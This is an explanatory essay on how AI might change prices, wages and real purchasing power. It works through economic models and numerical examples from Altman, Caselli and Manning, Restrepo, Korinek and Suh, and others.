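# AI, the price of goods and the price of human labour

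## What the question asks about prices, wages and purchasing power

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that used to need human thought, such as writing computer code, answering customers or reading legal documents. Firms adopt it largely to cut costs, which can lower prices. It can also lower the pay of people who do the same work, because firms can use the software instead. If both prices and pay fall, workers can buy more only if prices fall by a larger percentage.

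Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, predicted in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) that the price of many kinds of labour "will fall toward zero" once sufficiently powerful AI joins the workforce. He expected goods to become cheaper too, because labour is the main cost at many levels of the supply chain. For example, if robots use solar power to build a house on land the buyer already owns, from materials they mine on the site, the house costs little more than renting the robots, and the rent will be even lower if other robots made them. Moore's law is the observation that computer chips became twice as powerful for the same price about every two years. Altman asked readers to imagine the prices of housing, education, food and clothing halving every two years for decades. He did not expect workers to gain through their pay. He wrote that most people would end up worse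 off unless policy adapted, and he proposed taxes on companies and land to spread the wealth.

In *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2026) expects the price of goods to fall further than the price of labour. He argues that the better a machine is at a task, the more it lowers the price of what it produces, and that spending then shifts to things machines still do badly, where employers need people. Workers are therefore better off if AI outperforms them by a wide margin. If a machine is only slightly cheaper than a person, the worker loses the job and the customer saves almost nothing. Jones assumes that plenty of work remains for humans. If machines could do all of it, he thinks workers would receive a vanishingly small share of income, although their pay might still buy more than it does today.

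Altman has since qualified his claim. At a 2022 seminar, transcribed in GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), he stood by the essay's technological predictions but called its economic ones "probably bad". In *Three Observations* (2025) he expected the price of "many goods" to fall dramatically, where the essay had said "everything". Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 he said capitalism had depended on something of a balance of power between labour and capital, and that he doubted anyone knew what to do if AI upset it. Three months later, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want." Noah Smith (2026), in *AI's big messaging pivot*, suspects that the industry's unpopularity has something to do with the change of tone. The 2021 essay is still the plainest statement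 of the view that pay and prices will fall together.

### Wages, baskets and price levels

A nominal wage is pay in money, with no adjustment for prices. A real wage is what the pay can buy. To get from one to the other, statisticians take a basket, meaning the mix of goods and services that a household buys, housing included, and divide the nominal wage by what the basket costs. For changes of a few per cent, dividing comes to nearly the same thing as subtracting:

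growth of the real wage ≈ growth of the nominal wage − growth of the cost of the basket

Late in 2025, pay was growing by about 3.5% a year for the lowest-income quarter of Americans and 4.5% for the highest, according to Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta figures reported by Fortune (2025). Inflation was about 2.7%, so real pay was growing by roughly 0.8% at the bottom and 1.8% at the top. This calculation assumes that both groups buy the same basket of goods and services, which they do not.

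A relative price is the price of one thing measured against another, such as cloth against an hour of work. Relative prices change constantly, whatever happens to the general price level. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that used cars and trucks became 3.2% cheaper in the year to February 2026, while medical care services became 4.1% more expensive. A used car therefore became about 7% cheaper relative to medical care. Deflation is a fall in the general level of prices. Ben Bernanke (2002), then a governor of the US Federal Reserve, stressed in his speech *Deflation* that the fall must be general. He said that a price drop in one sector because productivity is rising faster there than elsewhere is not deflation, and that deflation almost always comes from a collapse in spending. Workers can therefore gain from AI without deflation. Central banks generally aim for inflation a little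 above zero, so the price of a basket of goods could keep rising, but more slowly than pay.

Pass-through is the share of a cost saving that reaches buyers as a lower price. Both *Technology and jobs* (2022), a review of the research literature, and *Automation and Taxation* (2021) state that the fall in consumer prices depends on pass-through. A firm that automates and keeps its prices unchanged raises its profits without raising anyone's real wage.

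The labour share is the part of income or output that goes to workers. *Technology and jobs* writes the real income of a whole economy as

I = (wL + rK) / P

where w is the wage, L the amount of labour, r the return on capital, K the amount of capital (machines, buildings, software) and P the price level. The labour share is wL as a fraction of wL + rK. A fall in P makes every dollar of income go further, but wages and returns to capital need not move together, and a country can grow richer while its wage-earners grow poorer.

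*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) argues that average wages can rise while the labour share falls, and estimates that further automation would now have that effect. This is possible because the average wage equals the labour share multiplied by output per worker. Workers who receive 60% of an output of 100 get 60; if automation raises output to 130 and cuts their share to 50%, they get 65. A falling labour share alone is therefore poor evidence that pay buys less.

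### How much of the basket gets cheaper

Suppose that a worker's pay falls by 20%, that the goods AI can help to produce halve in price, and that everything else costs what it did. If these automatable goods make up 30% of the basket, the basket becomes 15% cheaper. The worker has 80% of the old pay to meet 85% of the old cost, and 0.80 divided by 0.85 is 0.94, so the real wage falls by about 6%. If automatable goods make up 60% of the basket, its cost falls by 30%, and 0.80 divided by 0.70 is 1.14. The real wage rises by about 14%. (Subtraction would have given −5% and +10%. With changes this large one has to divide.)

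The two cases have the same pay cut and the same price cut, and differ only in the basket of goods bought. The table adds two more baskets and an extreme case in which the automatable goods become free.

| Automatable share of the basket | Real wage if those goods halve in price | Real wage if those goods become free |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | −14% | −6% |
| 30% | −6% | +14% |
| 40% | 0% | +33% |
| 60% | +14% | +100% |

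The break-even share is the fall in pay divided by the fall in price, here 20/50, or 40%. The household in the top row spends 15% of its money on automatable goods. Even if AI made those goods free, the household would save only 15%, which would not make up for a 20% pay cut.

Altman's halving of prices every two years has the same limit unless it applies to nearly everything. After ten years, a good that follows this path costs one thirty-second of its old price. If the whole basket follows it, the basket's cost falls by 97%. If only 30% of the basket does, the cost falls by 29%, and all later halvings combined could cut it by less than one more percentage point.

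The optimistic case is harder to make for much of what people buy. Food, shelter and clothing account for over 60% of the US consumer price index by weight, according to December 2025 figures reported by Advisor Perspectives. Altman observed that televisions, computers and entertainment had become cheaper in the United States over recent decades, while housing, healthcare and higher education had become much more expensive. His example of a robot-built house assumes the buyer already owns the land, but a tenant or first-time buyer has to pay for the land as well. William Gale, an economist at the Brookings Institution who replied to Altman at the GovAI seminar, gave haircuts as an extreme example of a service that takes about as long now as it did 300 years ago. He thought the prices of healthcare and education would also fall more slowly than the price of computing, because both rely heavily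 on labour and human contact.

Even a product that looks automatable has costs that automation does not reduce. Jones points out that corn sells at the farm gate for about 10 cents a pound, while a one-pound bag of corn chips costs about $4. If the corn were free, the chips would be 2.5% cheaper. The rest of the price covers transport, storage, processing, packaging and retail. An estimate of the automatable share should therefore count costs at each stage, because counting the products that AI helps to make would overstate it.

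The example assumes that firms pass on the whole cost saving, which may overstate what workers gain. If costs halve and firms pass on only half of the saving, prices fall by 25%, and the household with the 60% basket ends up 6% worse off, as the household with the 30% basket did in the original example. The example also assumes a fixed basket, which somewhat understates what workers gain, because people buy more of what has become cheap. Finally, the example starts after AI has made things cheaper, but *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports that building AI has so far pushed up some prices, including those of memory chips.

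### Wages inside prices, and wages as spending

In the example, pay and prices fell independently. In a real economy each depends on the other, so a forecaster cannot predict the two changes separately and subtract one from the other.

Prices include the cost of wages. Suppose a loaf takes one hour of work and nothing else, and the baker sells it for that hour's pay. If pay falls by 20%, so does the price, and an hour of work still buys one loaf. Cheap labour has made goods cheap, as Altman described, but the worker can buy no more than before. If wages are instead half the cost of the loaf, and the other half, rent and energy, doesn't change, the same pay cut lowers the price by only 10%, and an hour of work buys about 11% less bread. An hour of work buys more bread only if the loaf takes less labour, or if the other costs or the baker's margin shrink. Jones's argument relies on the first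 of these, a large rise in what an economy can produce with each hour of human work.

Wages are also the income that buys the goods. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models both roles. A firm that automates a task saves w − c, where w is the wage and c is the cost of the AI. Displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs and push the wage down, which shrinks the saving and discourages further automation. This effect, which the paper credits to the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, protects jobs by lowering wages. If the wage has to fall almost to c before firms stop automating, the purchasing power of even those who keep their jobs collapses. The owners of the AI might spend enough to keep up total demand and firms' sales, but that would support wages only to the extent that they bought things people make.

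The loop can also run in workers' favour. According to *Automation and Taxation*, lower prices raise real incomes, people consume more, and firms need more labour to meet the demand. The size of this effect depends on how strongly spending responds to income and on what people buy. *Technology and jobs* warns that evidence for one step, such as a fall in prices, does not establish the others.

### Average pay, displaced workers and speed

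People arguing about AI and wages often don't distinguish between the average worker's pay, the pay of people displaced by machines, and how fast pay and prices change. Someone can be right about one and wrong about the others.

If automation raises the real wages of nine out of ten equally paid workers by 10% and cuts the tenth's by 40%, the average rises by 5%. If the tenth finds no job at all, the average wage of people in work rises even more, by 10%, because it no longer includes the tenth. *Resolving the automation paradox* adds the same warning to its own optimistic estimate, noting that wages may fall in some sectors while the average rises.

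Jones uses the example of a shoemaker to make a hopeful point, but it also bears on displaced workers. A shoemaker who competes with a cheap machine has to sell shoes at the machine's price and so earns less. Because other goods have become cheap in the same way, an hour of shoemaking may still buy a good deal. But the shoemaker's hourly earnings fall by the same percentage as the price of shoes. If shoes drop by 60% and the basket of goods the shoemaker buys drops by 70%, the shoemaker is a third better off. If the basket drops by only 30%, the shoemaker is over 40% worse off. People in the trades that AI cheapens first and most lose purchasing power unless they can move to other work, and Jones accepts that the new job may be worse, especially for someone who was very good at the old one.

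How long any loss lasts depends on how quickly jobs and prices change. Gale's example at the seminar was the driverless car. If it replaced every Uber and Lyft driver overnight, the disruption would be severe, but over many years drivers would gradually leave the trade and find other jobs. Prices may also fall more slowly than pay. The worker with the 60% basket ends up 14% better off, but if the pay cut comes at once and the basket gets cheaper in equal steps over six years, the gain takes years to arrive. The worker is 16% worse off after one year, 11% after two and 6% after three, breaks even after four, and is better off after five. A mortgage makes the wait harder because the monthly payment is usually fixed and does not fall when prices do. Bernanke made the same point about debtors in a deflation, who must repay in dollars that have become harder to earn.

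## Economic models in which human labour is still needed

In *Robot Arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2017) used equations to study how new technology affects wages. They found that, under assumptions they consider plausible, better technology raises the average real wage in the long run. Fears that it will make workers in general poorer rest mostly on verbal arguments.

The starting argument is that automation lowers prices and customers spend what they save, which creates jobs elsewhere, many of them in old occupations. Forecasters who study only the jobs at risk miss these gains because the gains are small and scattered. Caselli and Manning concede that the argument "might not be watertight", and they use equations to show when it holds.

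### The one-good case

Suppose an economy makes a single good, which people can consume, use up in making more of it, or keep as a machine. Firms combine labour L, intermediate inputs X (things that production uses up, such as flour in a bakery) and capital K. Output is F(L, X, K, θ), where θ is the state of technology. A better technology gives more output from the same inputs, and may help workers or replace them.

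Caselli and Manning make three main assumptions. Returns to scale are constant, so doubling every input doubles output. Competition is perfect, so prices equal costs and each input earns its marginal product, which is what one more unit of it adds to output. The interest rate r is constant, so savers supply as much capital as firms want at that rate.

With the price of the good set at 1, a unit of capital costs a firm r + δ a year, where δ is the fraction that wears out. Under constant returns, payments to the inputs add up to the whole output, so workers receive what remains after the other two:

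wL = F(L, X, K, θ) − X − (r + δ)K

When technology improves, output rises directly, and firms also change how much X and K they use. Differentiating with respect to θ gives

L · dw/dθ = ∂F/∂θ + (∂F/∂X − 1) · dX/dθ + (∂F/∂K − (r + δ)) · dK/dθ

Both brackets are zero. Firms buy intermediate inputs until the last unit adds exactly the 1 that it costs, and capital until the last machine adds exactly r + δ. Extra inputs therefore earn what they add and no more, which leaves

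L · dw/dθ = ∂F/∂θ > 0

The wage rises, and workers receive the entire gain. Suppose 100 workers produce 1,000 units, of which 300 go to intermediate inputs and 200 to capital. The workers share the other 500, or 5 each. If a new technology adds 50 units, they share 550, so a 5% rise in output raises their pay by 10%.

The result holds even for technology that replaces workers. Manning, in *The Labour Market Impact of New Technology* (2018), explains that if the number of machines were fixed, a new technology could reduce what an extra worker adds to output, and so lower the wage. But machines would then earn more than r + δ, and savers would pay for more of them until the return fell back to that level. With more machines per worker, the wage would end up higher than before. The gain goes to labour because it is the only input the economy cannot produce more of.

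### Many goods and many kinds of worker

The full model has any number of goods and types of worker, and Caselli and Manning prove three results about it.

1. Average real wages rise if investment goods do not become dearer relative to consumer goods. Investment goods are the machines, buildings and software that firms use to produce other things.
2. No improvement in technology can lower the real wage of every type of worker.
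3. If workers can move freely between occupations, workers of every type gain.

The first result holds because somebody must receive the extra output. New capital earns only what it adds, and owners of existing capital gain at workers' expense only if their machines become more valuable relative to consumer goods. Otherwise, the gain goes to workers. The average here counts unemployed people as earning nothing, but it can still rise while most workers lose. The winners in the second result may be a very small group. The published version, Caselli and Manning (2019), states the second result more cautiously, calling a fall in all wages "unlikely".

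The condition on investment goods has generally held, because machinery has been getting cheaper relative to consumer goods for decades. In their online appendix, Caselli and Manning construct a case where it fails. One group of workers makes consumer goods and another makes machines. A new technology makes machines much more useful for producing consumer goods, but no easier to build. The price of machines rises, their owners receive more than the whole gain, and average wages can fall. A lasting shortage of AI chips would make this outcome more likely, though chips are only one part of the investment goods whose overall price matters for the condition.

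The third result depends on how easily people change occupation. Manning compared pay and employment across American occupations from 1980 to 2012. Relative pay changed little, even though some occupations grew enormously and others shrank. In his least favourable estimate, an occupation that doubled in size gained only about 4% in relative pay. He calls this evidence suggestive. It is consistent with young people avoiding declining trades, and is less reassuring for a 50-year-old whose skills are specific to one of them.

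The model also assumes that all consumers face the same price index, so it ignores differences between households' baskets.

### Scarce inputs, mark-ups and interest rates

Constant returns seem reasonable because a firm can always build a second factory like the first. The assumption fails if production needs something that nobody can make more of. In Manning's example, output from L workers and K machines is (L + θK)^α, with α below 1. As θ rises, each machine does more of what a worker does, an extra worker adds less to output, and the wage falls. The gains go to the owners of the fixed input that the formula leaves out, such as land or a rare earth that robots need. Caselli and Manning accept that this is possible but regard labour as the main fixed input today.

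Under imperfect competition, a firm's mark-up (the ratio of its price to its marginal cost) takes some income away from workers. Better technology still raises wages if the mark-up stays constant, but a rising mark-up can reverse this result. For example, if automation cuts the cost of producing a basket of goods by 5% at given wages, while firms raise their mark-up from 1.1 to 1.2, the basket becomes almost 4% more expensive.

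The constant interest rate is the most disputed assumption. According to Digitopoly's *an old result on automation and wages* (2019), Herbert Simon had derived the core of the theorem in 1965, and had also identified a rising interest rate as the way it could fail. Simon wrote the cost of a unit of output as

w · a + (1 + r) · b = 1

where a is the labour and b the capital that a unit requires. Suppose a unit takes 0.5 of labour and 0.4 of capital, and the interest rate is 5%. The wage must then be 1.16. A new method needs only 0.4 of labour but 0.5 of capital. At the old wage it costs 0.989, so firms adopt it. If the interest rate stays at 5%, competition for workers raises the wage to about 1.19. If the demand for capital pushes the interest rate up to 10%, the wage settles at 1.125, which is 3% lower than before. The new method is still the cheaper of the two, so firms keep using it.

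Caselli and Manning saw no clear reason for new technology to raise the interest rate, which in standard models depends on growth and on how patient people are. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, give one. In their model families build up wealth and sometimes lose it, for instance because an investment fails or a parent leaves nothing to the children. People who start again from nothing need a high return to save enough. Automation makes capital more important relative to labour, so the economy needs more saving, and the return rises permanently. Part of the productivity gain then goes to savers:

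productivity growth = labour's share × wage growth + capital's share × growth in the cost of capital

If capital receives 34.5% of income, a 10% increase in its cost absorbs a productivity gain of 3.45% before wages rise at all.

Moll and colleagues simulated automation in the United States from 1980 to 2014, setting the amount to match a rise in capital's share of income from 34.5% to 43%. They assumed that machines did the automated tasks 30% more cheaply than people, which raised overall productivity by 2.5%. In the simulation, the return to wealth rose from 6.5% to 7.2% and output grew by 11%, but the average wage was 3% lower by 2020 and 1% lower in the long run. When they held the return to wealth fixed, the same technology raised the average wage in the long run.

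Moll and colleagues estimate that the return investors earn on all their wealth, including businesses and shares, has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since 1980. Interest rates on government bonds fell for much of that period, but they argue that the return on all wealth is the one that matters. Their wage result also depends on the productivity gain being small. A gain several times larger would have raised wages despite the same increase in the return.

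### The wait for higher wages

Caselli and Manning compare two economies that have already settled down, one with better technology than the other. They do not model the transition between them, when capital is still catching up and Manning's case of the fixed stock of machines applies. In the main model of *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* (2018), real wages fall in the short run and eventually rise, but the rise can "easily take generations". If that is right, a theorem about the long run could be true without applying to anyone now working.

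### Displacement and productivity effects

The theorem shows whether the average wage rises or falls, but little about how much. To study the size of the change, economists often use Acemoglu and Restrepo's distinction between a displacement effect and a productivity effect, which *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) builds into a model of AI. The displacement effect is the fall in demand for workers when a machine takes over their tasks. The productivity effect is the rise in demand for workers in the remaining tasks when automation lowers costs and output grows.

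Suppose a good takes 10 hours of labour at $20 an hour, so it costs $200. A machine takes over 4 of those hours, working one hour for each hour of labour it replaces, and the firm passes the whole saving on to buyers.

| | Machine-hour costs $19 | Machine-hour costs $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour cost per unit | $120 | $120 |
| Machine cost per unit | $76 | $4 |
| Price | $196 (−2%) | $124 (−38%) |
| Hours of labour per unit | 6 (−40%) | 6 (−40%) |
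| Total hours if buyers spend the same sum on the good | −39% | −3% |

The displacement effect is the same in both columns, since workers lose $80 of pay on each unit. The buyer saves $4 of that with the expensive machine, because the other $76 pays for the machine, and saves $76 with the cheap one. If buyers spend their savings on more of the same good, nearly all the lost hours return with the cheap machine, but almost none with the expensive one. If they spend the money on something else, the jobs appear in another trade, provided that people do the work there.

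Economists call the first kind of machine "so-so" automation, which displaces workers without raising productivity much. The example supports Jones's claim that workers do better when a machine outperforms them by a wide margin, and it doesn't contradict Caselli and Manning. If this good were everything people bought, and displaced workers found other jobs at $20, an hour's pay would buy 2% more with the expensive machine and 61% more with the cheap one. Both are gains, but a 2% gain is easily lost to a rising interest rate or mark-up, or to a few years of unemployment.

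Lower wages also slow automation, but less so when machines are very cheap. If a worker earns $20 and a machine does the same work for $19, a pay cut of just over 5% removes firms' reason to install more of these machines. If the machine costs $1, it remains worth installing until pay has fallen by 95%. This feedback therefore gives workers little protection against very cheap AI, and they depend on the productivity effect instead.

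### How easily AI can replace labour

Yango's model measures the two effects. Firms use labour, ordinary physical capital and AI capital. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily they swap labour for AI: with σ = 2, a 1% rise in the wage relative to the cost of AI leads them to use 2% more AI per hour of labour. The effect on wages of 1% more AI capital is

(1 − α) · s − (1 − 1/σ) · s

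where α is physical capital's share of income (0.33) and s is AI's share of the income that labour and AI earn together (0.206). The first term is the productivity effect and the second is the displacement effect.

With σ = 2, a 10% larger stock of AI raises the real wage by 1.38% through the first term and lowers it by 1.03% through the second, a net rise of about 0.35%. Output rises by 1.38%, so the labour share falls by about 1%.

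More AI lowers the labour share whenever σ is above 1, but it lowers the wage only when σ is above 1/α, or about 3.03. At σ = 5, with the other numbers unchanged, 10% more AI would lower the wage by about 0.3%. Yango considers such values implausible, because published estimates for labour and capital mostly lie between 0.4 and 0.7, with one as high as 1.3. But those estimates describe capital in general, and Yango acknowledges that direct estimates for AI are scarce. Software that can do a clerk's whole job may be a much closer substitute for the clerk than older office equipment was, so the estimates for capital offer only modest reassurance that AI won't lower wages.

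The formula also holds physical capital fixed, which is why the wage can fall at all. Under Caselli and Manning's assumptions, firms would add buildings and equipment until the return on them was back to normal, and the wage would rise at any finite σ. In Yango's full simulation, however, savings are limited in the short run, so investment in AI at first crowds out investment in physical capital and the interest rate rises. The wage still rises, but only by about 0.03% when AI productivity improves by around 1%.

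*Resolving the automation paradox* also finds that wages rose in the United States while the labour share fell, from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. It estimates that the declining share accounted for about 16% of the growth in US real wages between 1954 and 2019. In the eleven other countries it covers, the share rose slightly after 1995, and the same method suggests that this held wages back.

This is close to the reverse of what Moll and colleagues found for the United States, because the two papers differ on how much automation raises output. In *Uneven Growth*, the labour share falls by 13% and output per worker rises by 11%, so the average wage, which is the product of the two, falls by about 3%. The American estimate in *Resolving the automation paradox* implies that a 1% fall in the labour share comes with a rise of roughly 3.4% in output per hour, so workers gain considerably. The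 first output gain is derived from an assumed 30% saving on each task and the second from a formula fitted to national totals, so neither was observed directly. The second estimate also assumes that innovation or investment caused the labour share to fall. If firms' market power caused it, wages would fall too.

### Whether lost pay reduces spending

All these models assume that firms can sell what they produce, but in *The AI Layoff Trap*, workers who lose their jobs buy less, so firms sell less. Suppose a task costs $20 if a person does it and $6 if AI does. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and those who lose their jobs recover 30% of their lost pay through new work or benefits. Each automated task then saves the firm $14 and removes $7 of spending from the industry. If ten equal firms share the market, the firm that automates loses only $0.70 of that $7, and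 its rivals lose the rest. Each firm therefore automates more than it would if all of them could agree on a limit. With these figures, firms in an industry with very many competitors would automate twice as much as would maximise their joint profits.

Wage cuts reduce the problem without removing it. If the wage in the example fell from $20 to $12, automating a task would save $6 instead of $14. Firms would automate less, but each would still ignore most of the spending that its rivals lost.

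The argument is weaker on real wages than on jobs and profits. In the basic version of the model, AI produces as much as the workers it replaces, so output never falls. Buyers spend less on the same quantity of goods, which lowers the price. Workers who keep their jobs at the old wage can buy more of the product, while displaced workers and owners lose. If the wage can also fall, workers who keep their jobs may lose too.

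The lost spending may also return. In the example, it would return in full if owners spent half of each $14 saving on the industry's products. If displaced workers moved to better-paid jobs, automation would increase spending, and firms would automate too little. According to the paper, past transitions often ended this way, but displaced workers have typically suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. The paper also describes the trap as a danger that would arise only if displacement were faster and wider than it had been by early 2026.

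In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Alex Imas imagines an island with 100 workers and 10 owners, who live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants only 10 of each a day. Self-operating nets then replace the fishers, who move to the coconut groves. They still earn wages, and because fish is now cheap they may be better off. Then someone invents a coconut harvester. The workers earn nothing and buy nothing, the owners still want only 200 items a day between them, and machines that could produce 10,000 stand idle. The workers can gain while their labour is still needed in the groves, and the economy collapses only when they have no other work to move to.

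Imas also gives a numerical version. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents. Another 38 units of spending do not depend on income, and total output is 100. AI cuts the labour share from 60% to 5% and prices by 30%, but people are nearly satisfied already, so the spending that does not depend on income rises only from 38 to 40. Output falls by almost half. The result is very sensitive to how much this spending rises. If cheaper goods raised it to 60, the labour share could fall to about 29% before output shrank. At 80, output would not shrink even if workers earned nothing.

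The calculation also leaves out what happens to the money owners save. Normally, extra saving lowers interest rates until firms borrow and invest it. Spending stays too low only if interest rates cannot fall far enough, or if firms see nothing worth investing in. This is the reverse of the problem in *Uneven Growth*, where automation makes capital scarce and pushes returns up. An economy could have one problem and later the other, but it is unlikely to have both at once.

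Imas thinks AI will probably not shrink the economy. He expects automation to be gradual and people to keep an advantage in work that needs physical presence or trust. He doubts that the rich will run out of things to want, since earlier generations did not imagine air conditioning or video games. He also expects governments to act before output falls. However, he thinks weak spending could still slow growth.

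## Economic models in which machines can do all human work

On Imas's island, workers gained from machines until the coconut harvester replaced them in the last job open to them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all economically valuable human work, would bring a whole economy to that point. Noah Smith argues that people could still be hired, and that their pay need not fall to almost nothing, even when a better machine is available for every job. He makes this argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 essay on his blog Noahpinion that he reposted with clarifications in 2026.

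### Comparative advantage and the price of compute

Smith's argument is based on opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative given up. He borrows a textbook example of a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway, because typing would take time away from making deals. The secretary is slower but has the lower opportunity cost, which economists call a comparative advantage in typing. AI is similarly limited by compute (computing capacity), which people don't need and of which the world has only so much at any time. If compute has better uses, it can make economic sense to leave a job to a person who does it worse than AI would.

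Suppose an hour of compute can be used either for research worth $1,000 or for five lessons, while a person can teach one lesson an hour. Each AI lesson costs $200 in forgone research, so a school will pay a human teacher up to $200 a lesson. If compute becomes so abundant that its best other use is worth only $5 an hour, an AI lesson costs $1, and a school will pay a human teacher at most $1 a lesson.

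Whether the teacher ends up poorer depends on what the teacher buys. If AI makes all of it, its cost falls by 99.5%, as the price of a lesson did, and the income from a lesson buys as much as before. If half of the teacher's spending goes to things that depend on land and don't get cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half, and the teacher's real wage falls by about 99%. The table is based on the assumptions that teachers earn the most a school would pay and that the prices of AI-made goods change along with the price of compute.

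| Best other use of an hour of compute | Most a school would pay per lesson | Real wage if AI makes the whole basket | Real wage if half the basket depends on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $400 | unchanged | +33% |
| $1,000 | $200 | starting point | starting point |
| $100 | $20 | unchanged | −82% |
| $5 | $1 | unchanged | −99% |

Smith expects something like the top row. He argues that more abundant AI makes society richer, and that its spending bids up the value of compute's best uses, so no amount of compute would make human work worthless. But a teacher's pay depends on the value of one more hour of compute, which can fall while the total value of compute rises. Similarly, water is worth more in total than diamonds, but one more litre costs almost nothing because water is so abundant.

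The blogger Steve Newman raised a different objection in emails that he published as *Conversation with Noah Smith*. He asked why the owners of AI would not put every spare resource into more chip factories. Farmland could hold solar panels, and the electricity that lights homes could power the construction work. Smith replied that comparative advantage protects workers only if something specific to AI limits its growth. He cited Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. He suggested that governments could cap the electricity that data centres use if that limit is too weak. The two agreed that many people would become very poor if AI could replace all human skills and there were no natural limit, no legal limit and no sharing of wealth. Newman does not expect a serious natural limit. Smith states the condition at the start of his 2026 note,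 where he says the danger is that AI will "gobble up all the land and energy".

### Pay tied to the compute that would replace the worker

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what people would earn if compute were always finite but kept growing. He defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of work with some finite amount of compute. If α units of compute can do what a person does in an hour, then L hours of human work and Q units of compute together produce

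X = L + Q/α

of that kind of work.

Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Bottleneck work is essential for growth, meaning output cannot keep rising unless the economy does more of this work or the work's value rises without limit. His possible examples include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay fixed in amount while the economy grows, without becoming extremely expensive. He suggests the arts, hospitality, design and perhaps academic economics as examples.

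Machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people would otherwise hold back growth. This seems to conflict with comparative advantage, which many people take to mean that humans and AI will each specialise. Restrepo replies that when one trading partner is far larger than the other, the large one makes both goods and its costs set their relative price. If all work is bottleneck work, the output of the whole economy becomes

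Y = A × (Q + H)

where H is the compute it would take to replace all human workers and A is the output from one more unit of compute. A person then earns A × α. If a unit of compute adds 50 cents' worth of goods and it takes 100 units to replace an hour of someone's work, that person earns $50 an hour. People in supplementary work that machines leave alone earn less than this ceiling. So many people are available to do it that their pay is too low to justify using compute instead.

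More compute does not raise the $50. If H is 100 and Q grows from 100 to 9,900, the labour share falls from 50% to 1% while every worker's real wage stays the same. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain and 10^21 for the world's AI chips in early 2023. By those estimates, the chips would equal 1,000 to 100,000 brains. The long-run limit might be 10^54 operations a second, so the labour share could fall very close to zero.

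Restrepo is more hopeful about the level of wages. He proves that workers' total pay would be at least as high as before AGI. If 1% of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as people did before, they would produce 1% of the old output, assuming constant returns to scale. If the economy was already efficient, their move could not raise total output, so they must have been adding at least that much where they were. In a competitive market, workers earn what they add.

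The proof covers total pay, so some workers can still lose. It also assumes that people and compute are the only scarce resources. A zone without AI would need land and energy, and it would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo acknowledges this but expects AI to help expand such resources. He also shows that the sum of wages and income from land would still rise. A tenant could still be worse off, because the gain might go to landowners. Finally, "before AGI" in the proof means an economy with no compute at all. Today's computers already raise many people's pay, so wages could fall below their present level without contradicting the result.

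Wages also depend on the path to AGI. If compute is the main constraint, machines take over work gradually and total wages rise along the way. If compute is plentiful and better algorithms are the constraint, each breakthrough hits a group of workers at once. People whose skills are the last obstacle to automating something earn a large premium, which they lose as soon as AI can do the last of their tasks. Smith also worries that if AI took over medicine for a decade and its compute then became more valuable elsewhere, medical schools might have withered by the time patients needed human doctors again.

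### The race between automation and investment

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) show how far wages could fall from a peak. They break all work into tiny tasks and rank them by the compute a machine needs to do them. As technology improves, machines can do harder tasks. The tasks complement one another, so doing more of one does not make up for a lack of another. On a task that machines can do, one unit of capital does as much as one worker.

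Labour stays scarcer than capital as long as the share of tasks that machines can do is below

K / (K + L)

where K is the amount of capital and L the number of workers. With ten units of capital per worker, this threshold is 10/11, or 91%. Beyond it, too little human-only work remains to occupy everyone. Some people have to do tasks that machines also do, and all workers earn what a unit of capital earns.

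Wages start to fall before the threshold. In an example with ten units of capital per worker and strongly complementary tasks, the wage peaks at nearly seven times its level without automation, when machines can do about 82% of tasks. By the time they can do 91%, it has fallen by 85%, back to its level without automation. The model is therefore consistent with Restrepo's result, despite the large fall from the peak. In the main simulations, machines already do 61% of tasks at the start, and full automation leaves the wage about 64% below its starting level. Caselli and Manning's theorem does not exclude this, because it assumes a constant interest rate and here the return on capital roughly triples.

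The 64% figure is illustrative because it assumes, for simplicity, that one unit of capital can do the work of one worker. If it took three units, a worker would end up earning as much as three units of capital. Nobody knows the true ratio for machines that don't exist yet.

Investment can delay or prevent the fall, because more capital raises the threshold. Korinek and Suh work out the balance between investment and automation for an economy that never runs out of harder tasks for people. In their simulations, long-run wage growth depends on the speed of automation as follows.

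| Share of the remaining human-only tasks automated each year | Long-run growth in wages per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 14% | 8% |
| more than 18% | none, after a fall to the level of capital's earnings |

The high growth rates come from assuming that a unit of capital can eventually produce half its own cost every year. Faster automation raises wages until investment can no longer keep up, and then lowers them. This pattern matters more than the specific numbers. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes similar opposing effects near full automation. Workers' income shrinks as fewer tasks need people, but better tools can offset some of the loss by making people more productive in the remaining tasks.

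If the supply of harder tasks runs out, wages collapse however much people save. In a simulation where machines can do everything after 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before that point. If full automation takes five years, they collapse after about three. In another scenario, AI automates many tasks quickly but a long tail of hard ones remains. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up. When workers differ in skill, pay keeps rising for a shrinking group of the most skilled, while everyone else's falls to the cost of using a machine for the same work.

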